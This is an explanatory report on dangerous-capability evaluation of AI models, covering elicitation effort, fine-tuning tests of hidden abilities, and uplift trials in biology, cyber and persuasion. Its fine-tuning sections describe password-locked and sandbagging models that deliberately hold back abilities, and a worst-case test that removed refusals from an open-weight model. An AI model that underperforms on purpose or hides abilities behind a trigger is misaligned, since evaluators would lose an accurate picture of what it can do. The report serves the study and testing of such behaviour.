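METR's agents work without human input, whereas people who use Claude Code or Codex often check the work as it goes. An expert can notice that a model is stuck and suggest another approach. When Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of AISI's simulated industrial network, an attacker who knew such networks well might have helped it get through.

An expert's help during the test raises the score, but the result then reflects the expert's skill as well as the model's. Testers can separate the two only if they record each intervention and know what the expert could have done alone.

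The table gives what a report should disclose about each condition, and the kinds of user that a restrictive and a generous setting represent.

| Condition | What to disclose | Restrictive setting | Generous setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text, and how many versions the testers tried | Someone typing an ordinary request | Someone who has practised or copies published prompts |
| Refusals | Model version, share of runs refused, scoring rule | A user who gives up when refused | A user with a jailbreak or the weights |
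| Tools and scaffold | Names, versions, internet access, alternatives tried | A person with a chat window | A programmer who builds agents |
| Attempts | Number, feedback, how the testers chose the answer | Someone who can't recognise a working answer | Someone who can check each answer at once |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, turns, time and money | A casual user | A criminal group or a state |
| Human help | Who helped, when and how | A model working alone | An expert working with the model |

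### Deciding when to stop

No one can try every combination of these settings, so testers need a rule for when to stop. They can start with the actor in the threat model. AISI's protocol distinguishes malicious actors by skill at elicitation, subject knowledge and access to computing. If testers have clearly surpassed the actor in all three, further effort adds little to a claim about that actor.

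METR's guidelines describe how to use that effort. Testers work on a development set of tasks and keep a separate test set for the final measurement, so that they don't tailor the prompts and scaffold to the tasks that produce the score. After each round they read the failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds:

- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that works for almost any task. Refusals, crashes and cut-off instructions are examples.
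- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea.
- *Trade-offs* have an easy fix for one task that may cause trouble in others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one told to hurry may make mistakes elsewhere.

Testers stop when they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may also stop after dealing with the five most important causes. They then run the test set and repair any spurious failures there, but not the real ones.

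Reading failed runs uncovers faults. When METR compared scaffolds, it found that the scoring software had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs. But reading runs is slow. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs of cyber tasks, and many of the records are more than 10,000 words long.

METR calls its guidelines informed guesses and had not yet used the whole procedure when it published them. It warns that testers will overestimate a model if they excuse real failures as spurious, and underestimate it if a fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure. METR therefore wants testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally for another team to then try finding one. Outside testers may not know enough to make that declaration alone. When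 METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks relied on OpenAI's assurances, including one that METR hadn't missed any elicitation techniques.

Testers can also stop when more effort no longer raises the score. The AISI researchers treat a model's score as flat if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it rises at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, a model can gain at most one success in that doubling and still count as flat. On AISI's short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds and their remaining failures are weak evidence of inability.

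A success rate that stays flat as the token budget grows can also mislead, because a limit on turns or a badly designed scaffold can stop a model from improving however many tokens it has. A model that never succeeds produces a flat line at zero whether it lacks the ability or the set-up is broken. To tell which, testers need other evidence, such as partial credit or a reference model that succeeds in the same set-up.

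AISI and Irregular also suggest looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 a run, Team B's three successes in 100 would cost about $333 each. The figure usually falls as the token budget grows, then rises again as extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who wants to make money would sensibly stop at the lowest point, but a state that needs to enter one particular network might keep paying well beyond it.

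### Whether the score measures the testers

METR hopes that a small, experienced team could complete its procedure within a month. Few users would spend a month preparing a model for a task, so the final score may measure the testers' skill and overstate what the model does in ordinary use. There is some evidence for this. When the AISI researchers counted only the first or last answer in each run, which they consider closer to real use, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

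The objection is right for claims about ordinary users. If a developer wants to know what a curious teenager could do with a chat subscription, the testers should use a chat window and a modest number of prompts. The objection fails for claims about a determined attacker, who may have the same skill as the testers or be able to hire someone who does. Some of the testers' skill also ends up in software, and once somebody publishes a good scaffold, people who could not have written it can use it.

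Elicitation can go too far even when the claim is about a powerful attacker. If testers use an answer key to tell the model which of its toxin recipes is correct, they give it information that no attacker has. The appropriate level of elicitation is the most that the attacker could plausibly manage, with some allowance for the testers' oversights.

That level changes over time, since a run that only a well-funded group can afford today may be cheap in a few years. If testers publish scores across a range of budgets, readers can see what a poorer attacker could do now and might do once prices fall.

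## Fine-tuning as a test condition

Someone who holds a model's weights can change the model itself, not only its prompts, tools and computing budget. Testers simulate this by fine-tuning the model before they run the task. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example problems with good answers, called demonstrations, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable.

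Fine-tuning can remove refusals, which is how developers make a helpful-only version of a model. It can also bring out skills that the testers did not elicit through prompting. It also shows what an attacker with the weights could get the model to do, which matters if the developer plans to publish the weights or fears that somebody will steal them.

### Revealing an ability and creating one

When a model fails a task and then succeeds after fine-tuning, the training may have revealed an ability the model already had or created a new one. The scores alone don't show which happened. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can score the same before training, and both can improve with more examples.

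Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, because fine-tuning differs from the original training only in degree. For them, success after fine-tuning is direct evidence only about the new model. If the fine-tuning took very little compute compared with the original training, they also count success as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard the ability is to bring out by the amount of compute needed.

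That leaves open how much training counts as very little. In an online discussion, one participant proposed two standards. A model is "capable of" a task if it would do the task after fine-tuning on at most about 1,000 examples written by people who know how to do it. Testers "can get it to do" the task if they could succeed with a large budget, such as 1% of the cost of the original training. The participant thought that a training run on that budget might well give the model abilities it could not have used before.

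Both standards have practical problems. Testing 1,000 abilities, each at 1% of the original training cost, would cost a developer ten times as much as the original training. Some cheap runs will also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The number of examples is only a rough measure of training, because a full worked solution contains far more information than the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and testers can train on one example many times.

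Donoway and colleagues measure what the model absorbs from training in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, encoding that answer with the model's predictions takes −log2(p) bits, so an unexpected answer costs more. They add up the cost of each training answer when the model first meets it, then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost with the finished model:

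excess description length = (ℓ1 + ℓ2 + … + ℓn) − n × L

Here ℓ1 is the model's loss on the first answer, ℓ2 is its loss on the second after training on the first, and so on. L is its average loss on a new answer once training is finished.

For example, the first ten of 100 answers might take 50 bits each to encode, and the other 90 might take 20 bits each. If the finished model also needs 20 bits for a new answer, it has absorbed 2,300 − 2,000 = 300 bits. If the testers instead use a million examples, the average might be 13 bits per answer during training and 10 bits at the end, so the model has absorbed 3 million bits. A large gain in skill from 300 bits suggests that the model already had most of the skill, whereas 3 million bits could include a lot of new skill. Some of the early gain may come only from learning the format of the answers.

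Another way to separate the two cases is to restrict the training. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, let training adjust only a random part of the weights it would normally change. They tried this on a Qwen model that responds to certain hard-to-find prompts by falsely claiming to have run code. Training 5% of these weights brought out this behaviour at 64% of the level that unrestricted training reached. Two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, stayed at zero, though this difference between the behaviours disappeared when training was unrestricted.

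The models in these experiments were capable of all the behaviours and differed in how readily they showed them, so the experiments concern tendencies. Kane and colleagues didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit. Testers would need further evidence before using the method to decide whether a model has a dangerous skill.

### What each training budget supports

Suppose a test uses 300 programs, each with a different security flaw. The model gets one attempt at each program and succeeds if it writes code that exploits the flaw. Testers repeat the test after fine-tuning the model on 100 worked solutions for other programs, and again after fine-tuning it on a million.

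| Training | Successes | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 300 | With these prompts and tools, the model exploits fewer than 1% of such flaws (95% confidence) |
| 100 examples | 120 of 300 | Someone with the weights and 100 worked solutions can make a version that exploits about 40% |
| A million examples | 285 of 300 | An organisation with the weights, a million worked solutions and enough computing can make a version that exploits about 95% |

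The result after 100 examples is consistent with the claim in the top row, but it suggests that the claim may not hold for other prompts. The model probably had much of the skill already, and a better prompt might bring it out. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't claim that the model is unable to exploit such flaws, because a lone programmer could collect 100 solutions and fine-tune the model on them.

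The result after a million examples is only weak evidence about the original model. To find out where the skill came from, the testers could train a weaker model on the same examples. If that model also reached 95%, the skill came mostly from the examples, and an attacker who had them would hardly need the original model. If the original model had still scored zero after a million examples, the developer could have claimed that even a well-funded organisation could not train it to do the task, at least with that data and training method.

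To assess a claim about an attacker, testers need to know what training the attacker has the resources to do and how often the tuned model would succeed. They can leave open whether the training revealed the ability or created it. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability, while teaching a new one takes more information and a more predictable amount of resources. The distinction matters more for a claim about what a model might do on its own, because the model can't use a skill that only further training would give it.

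### When failure after fine-tuning is good evidence

If a model still fails after fine-tuning, testers may want to conclude that it would also fail in deployment. Redwood Research sets out what they would have to show, assuming that they train the model on one set of tasks and measure it on another:

1. Anything that makes the model underperform on the test tasks also makes it underperform on the training tasks.
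2. The training signal penalises that underperformance.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

A model may underperform because it is reluctant to do harm, imitates what a person would write, or deliberately holds back. Helpful-only training can remove a cause that affects many kinds of tasks, such as a general reluctance to do harm. If the cause affects only the dangerous task, testers need to train the model on that task or a similar one.

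The argument can fail if there are too few tasks. A developer with ten dangerous tasks might use five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and it is in the test set, the training never penalises the underperformance. Making the two sets more alike reduces this risk, but it also makes the training more likely to teach the model the skill. Redwood Research thinks even GPT-2 could learn to behave differently whenever a prompt contained a particular date, so success after such training wouldn't show that a model already had the skill.

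Poor demonstrations or grading can weaken the training signal, since people can only demonstrate work they can produce and graders can only reward good work they recognise. A model's best strategy may also differ from a human's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models called the scoring function about eight times as often as people did. A model that learned to copy people might therefore do worse than one that developed its own approach.

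Even with a good signal, training may leave some underperformance in place. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a few may not be enough. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) fine-tuned models on four, eight or 16 demonstrations and repeated each experiment five times. The results of full fine-tuning varied less with more demonstrations, so a single run with four could understate a model's ability by chance. Training may also fail to remove rare underperformance, which has little effect on the training score. Reinforcement learning, in addition, can strengthen only the successes that the model happens to produce.

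Redwood Research regards the effectiveness of fine-tuning as an empirical question. One way to investigate it is to hide a known ability in a model and see whether fine-tuning recovers it.

### Experiments with hidden abilities

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned each model without the password and measured how much of its ability came back.

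On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had locked each subject with a different password.

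More demonstrations didn't make up for poor ones. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the tuned model did better than that model but often stayed far below its known ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for weapons-related and hacking skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version. They think their result weakens the conclusions such tests can support.

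Reinforcement learning often worked without any demonstrations if the locked model sometimes gave a good answer. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so bad at the subject that there were few correct answers to reward during training.

The experiments were encouraging, but these models may have been unusually easy to unlock. The researchers had locked most of them by fine-tuning finished models. When they trained small models with the lock from the start, recovering the ability took two to four times as much data. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues more generally that success with an easily unlocked model is weak evidence that a method will work on harder cases.

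In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tasks, and a second team had to identify those two. Training on one correct demonstration of the tested task restored full performance in both, although the result for one model came from later analysis because the second team ran out of time to try it. Training the models not to refuse didn't help either of them, and training on other tasks didn't help the model that underperformed on only one task. A helpful-only version may therefore not show a model's full ability, and testers can't assume that training on some dangerous tasks will bring out that ability on the rest.

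The study also found that training on even a single example can do more than remove underperformance. One ordinary model gained ten percentage points on a set of hard science questions. Most of the models learned to win almost every game of noughts and crosses by copying the winning moves from the demonstration, which worked because the opponent always played the same way. On a hacking test, one of the underperforming models gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from the password. Either the training had added skill or the password hadn't brought out everything the model could do.

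Ordinary models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Even with training allowed, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly. Not knowing why a model improved is less of a problem for an inability claim, which depends on the model's best performance.

### A worst-case test of open weights

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, should test the changes that a malicious person could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger version as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

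For the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to remove refusals, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. This training cut refusals to almost zero without damaging the model's general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

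The study compared the tuned model with open-weight models from other developers and with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High capability level. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it scored one point higher, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. In cybersecurity, training made little difference. The model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Neither the trained model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

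Repeated attempts would have helped an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges with 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching a private copy of the software for flaws might make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably would not.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the tuned model didn't reach High in either field. The biology comparison supports this only if the company was right that o3 was below High and the tests covered the skills that matter. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple scaffolds. They add that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Still, they used the company's most effective reinforcement-learning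 methods, which few attackers at the time could have matched. The result applies only to gpt-oss, and they warn that even small open models may eventually reach High.

### Why published weights require a wider claim

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can limit its claim to what customers can do there. If customers can fine-tune the model through a service such as OpenAI's, the claim has to cover that fine-tuning too. The developer can also withdraw the model if a later test goes badly.

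Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses these controls. Its claim has to cover attackers who remove refusals, train the model on any data they can obtain and build their own scaffolds, as well as methods that nobody has invented yet, because the developer can't recall the copies. An expiry date is much less useful here, since the developer could learn of the danger from a bad result next year but would have no way to remove it.

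The developer therefore has to forecast how much fine-tuning and scaffolds will improve and leave a safety margin. Wallace and colleagues add that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each model was only slightly more capable than those already available.

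## Choosing what to compare the model with

A model can be very good at a dangerous task and still add no risk if the people who want to do the task already have the means. A developer that publishes a model's weights may therefore defend the decision by pointing to equally capable models that anyone can already download.

A model that fails a task on its own can still provide uplift, for instance by telling a novice why her cells keep dying. How much uplift testers find depends on how they measure it and on what else they assume the person has.

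### Difference, ratio and time saved

Testers can express uplift as the difference between the success rates with and without the model, as the ratio of those rates, or as the time the model saves. The table gives the difference and the ratio for a hypothetical model that helps people make a toxin.

| Person | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
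| Novice | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 percentage points | 5 |
| Trained chemist | 40% | 60% | 20 percentage points | 1.5 |

The model increases the novice's chance of success by a larger ratio, but it adds far more percentage points to the chemist's. If 1,000 people of each kind tried, the model would lead to about four extra successes among the novices and 200 among the chemists. But the world has many more novices than chemists. If 100,000 novices and 100 chemists tried, there would be about 400 extra successes among the novices and 20 among the chemists. Neither measure shows how dangerous the model is without an estimate of how many people will try.

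*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* favors the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it, which is easy to understand and allows comparisons between tasks scored on different scales. The ratio is infinite when nobody succeeds without the model, and the paper says that result should receive the closest scrutiny.

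A ratio is unreliable when the baseline is low. In a trial with 20 people in each group, one success with the model and none without it would make the ratio infinite. Ratios of scores can mislead too. If a plan's score doubles from 20 to 40 out of 100, but every plan below 80 would fail in practice, the person still can't succeed. Reports should give the success rates with and without the model, so that readers can work out both the difference and the ratio.

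Time saved can matter even when the eventual success rate stays the same. If a model cuts a project from twelve months to three, the police have less time to notice the project, and the attacker can try four times in a year. In a trial with a deadline, some of the time saved is measured as a higher success rate, because people who would have finished late now finish in time.

An uplift ratio also doesn't measure the increase in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future laboratory trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. One likely reason is that an outbreak also requires someone who wants to cause one, and help with laboratory work doesn't make more people want to.

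### What the person already has

Suppose a lone programmer using a new model breaks into a certain kind of company network in 6% of attempts. The model's uplift depends on what he would use without it.

| What he has without the new model | Success without it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.1% | 5.9 points | 60 |
| The internet and free software | 1% | 5 points | 6 |
| Last year's AI models | 4% | 2 points | 1.5 |
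| A rival's current model | 5.5% | 0.5 points | 1.1 |

A developer could truthfully report any of these rows, and developers do use different ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that some compare a model with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model and some with their competitors' models. The result is usually called marginal risk, the difference in risk from a chosen baseline. Two companies can therefore both report low marginal risk but mean different things by it. The policies also vary in wording. OpenAI's refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance", a phrase that does not by itself settle which tools count.

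Most published trials compare the model with the internet alone. That comparison is becoming artificial, because search engines now answer many queries with AI-written summaries, which experimenters have to block. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead uses a rival open-weight model, Kimi K3, as the baseline in a trial of the company's own open model. That is the natural baseline for measuring what one more open release adds. But the trial had only ten participants in each group and no laboratory work, so readers can conclude very little from the lack of a significant difference.

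A rival developer's model belongs in the baseline only if the person could use it for the task. If the model refuses dangerous requests and the person has no jailbreak, they can't get its help, however high its scores.

The person's skill matters as much as the tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts may gain less because they already know most of what the model could tell them. If so, uplift would peak at intermediate skill levels, and a trial that recruited only novices or only experts would miss the peak.

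*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. But the models working alone often beat the novices using them.

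That gap can be large. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%. The novices evidently drew out only part of what the models could offer, so their uplift underestimates the gain for anyone who knows when to copy the model's answer.

### One AI, several human opponents

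When someone would hand the whole job to the AI, the alternative is to hire a person. For example, a political campaign that uses a chatbot to talk to voters might otherwise pay canvassers. Testers can then compare the AI directly with the people it would replace, but they have to choose which people to use for the comparison.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. From these changes in rating, the researchers subtracted the average change after a conversation with a chatbot about something non-political. The AI outperformed every group, but by very different amounts.

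| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| The best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |

The AI's lead over ordinary workers is nearly twice its lead over debaters. Ordinary workers are the better comparison for a fraudster who would otherwise write his own messages, and the canvassers are better for a campaign with money to spend. Neither comparison covers a campaign manager who uses AI to coach her staff, because the AI in this study worked alone.

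Coaching the debaters against the AI narrowed its lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points when the researchers compared each group with the AI in the same experiment. When the AI had to write replies of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 1.6). So the AI's advantage depended on how fast and how much it could write, and a platform that limited both might remove that advantage.

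The comparison also depended on when the effects were measured. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, but the ratio of the effects rose from about 1.8 to nearly 5. The later ratio means little, because the human effect was by then indistinguishable from zero.

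In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. This is a ratio of increases, and the ratio of total donations would be smaller if people gave anything after the neutral conversation. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

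### Fixed and moving baselines

Testers also have to choose a date for the baseline. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do before language models existed, stays the same from one release to the next. A moving baseline includes whatever is available when the developer releases the model.

Suppose an attacker without AI succeeds in 1% of attempts. Developers then release ten models in turn, and each raises the attacker's success rate by another 0.5 percentage points, so he succeeds in 6% of attempts with the tenth. Suppose also that a rule requires safeguards for any model with an uplift of at least 2 percentage points. If evaluators compare each new model with the best earlier one, they measure an uplift of only 0.5 points each time, and the rule never applies, although the attacker's success rate has risen sixfold. If they compare each model with the attacker's success rate without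 AI, the rule applies to the fourth model and every one after it.

Now suppose another company releases an eleventh model exactly as good as the tenth. Its uplift over the fixed baseline is 5 points, although an attacker who couldn't get it would use the tenth model and succeed just as often. The company has to pay for safeguards that may not prevent any attacks.

The main argument for a moving baseline is that a developer controls only its own release, so it should ask what that release changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. It says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. It also says that a comparison on the day of release can't determine how much harm will follow, since people may fine-tune the model afterwards.

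*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with existing models a slippery slope. As developers release more models each year, each developer can justify a new model by comparing it with the last one, and the total risk could grow exponentially. The paper's main concern is open weights, because nobody can recall them.

A moving baseline also lets companies use one another's models as an excuse. If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can say that its own model added nothing because the other was available, even though the two together added all of the danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a similar worry that, if the baseline includes models competitors are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

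A fixed baseline gets harder to measure over time. In a few years, testers who want to know what people could do without AI will struggle to find participants who haven't learned from it. One alternative is to estimate the baseline from records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for attacks such as ransomware and phishing. These estimates keep the baseline fixed, but they depend heavily on experts' guesses where records are sparse.

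The moving baseline suits a company deciding whether one release will change anything, but a regulator needs the fixed baseline because it is responsible for the combined effect of all the releases. Since the regulator relies on the companies' results, companies should report both, with dates. The developer of the eleventh model would then report that it adds nothing to the models available that month but adds 5 points to what attackers could do without AI. The moving baseline should arguably include only open-weight models, since a closed model that makes a release look harmless today could be withdrawn next month.

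### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory trial that CSIS summarises, tested whether models help novices with practical work. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

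Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

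The primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was not statistically significant.

People with access to the models did better on other measures. They succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into a finished virus.

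Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a more than twofold improvement, and they put the probability of some improvement at 85.5%. An analysis chosen afterwards is weaker evidence than one fixed in advance, but this one used much more of the data than an analysis based only on the nine people who completed everything.

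### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no uplift"

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the model made no difference. A non-significant result can still be compatible with a large difference. In this trial, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results were compatible with the models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

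The trial's designers had expected far more people to finish, with completion rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with the models. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates actually observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

To show that uplift is absent, testers must reverse the burden of proof, as they do when they test whether a success rate is below p0. Before the trial, they choose a margin, the smallest uplift that would concern them. They then assume the uplift is at least that large and reject this assumption only if the upper confidence limit for the uplift falls below the margin. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a two-sided version, which tests against a lower limit as well as an upper one, but only the upper limit matters for an inability claim.

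The conclusion depends heavily on the margin. By a standard approximation, the upper 95% limit on the difference in completion rates in the laboratory trial is about 5 percentage points. If the researchers had set a margin of 10 points in advance, they could have ruled out an uplift that large, but they couldn't have done so with a margin of 1 point. Likewise, the interval for the ratio excludes a fivefold uplift, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives as an example of an effect worth detecting, but it doesn't exclude a twofold one.

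Small margins need very large trials. The table assumes that 6.6% of people succeed without the model, that the model truly adds nothing, and that testers want an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence.

| Margin | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 76 |
| 5 percentage points | about 300 |
| 1 percentage point | about 7,600 |

A trial of this size can therefore rule out an uplift of 10 points, which would more than double the success rate. Whether a developer can tolerate a smaller uplift depends on how many people might try. Detecting an uplift of 1 point would require training 15,200 novices in virology, and a trial that large is unlikely.

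The advice on testing several outcomes at once also depends on what the trial is trying to show. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that a strict correction such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, because it makes a harmful effect harder to detect. That is right for a trial that looks for uplift. In a trial that tries to show there is no uplift, the same correction makes that conclusion harder to reach, so using it is the more cautious choice.

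### Whether newer models would do better

The models in the trial date from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence about current models unless the obstacle was one that better models can't remove. One possible obstacle of this kind is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire only by doing the work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17 and the right way to join them. A good enough model could have made both choices without any lab work.

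According to the original coding, 56 people in the group with the models requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them succeeded. That made poor lab technique look like the main problem. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, some of them wrong. The notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong fragments in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

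Bad advice was therefore a large part of the obstacle, at least in this task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They infer from the better advice that later trials could find more uplift, but no novice has yet followed that advice in a comparable published trial. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, and Reflection AI describes its own laboratory trials as early-stage.

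### The case for uplift studies, and its difficulties

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that developers should make uplift studies a standard part of safety testing. Benchmarks measure the model alone. Expert reviewers judge its answers but don't use them, and red-teamers usually stop once they have obtained a harmful answer, without checking whether anyone could act on it. None of these methods measures how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it.

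The paper recommends comparing at least three groups: people without the model, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing the last two shows whether participants contribute anything or only pass on the model's answers. In Zhang's study, this comparison showed that novices often made the results worse.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than it looks. One of the laboratory trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two well-known biology benchmarks. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, and the trial took a team of four more than a year.

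*Delay* is harder to overcome. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the trial was running. The same author proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model in between. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* goes further and proposes predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with human trials reserved for spot checks and worrying forecasts. There is very little data to support such predictions. The paper's review lists nine results, four of them without an uplift figure. It also lists two ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nominally the same task, 2.1 in one study and 1.5 in another.

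Ethics limits what testers can ask people to do, and even a harmless proxy task may teach participants skills they could misuse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests validating a proxy by checking whether uplift on it predicts uplift on the target task. It sets the minimum correlation at 0.25, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation. More fundamentally, nobody can measure uplift on the most dangerous targets, so testers can validate proxies only against milder tasks and have to assume that the relationship holds for the dangerous ones.

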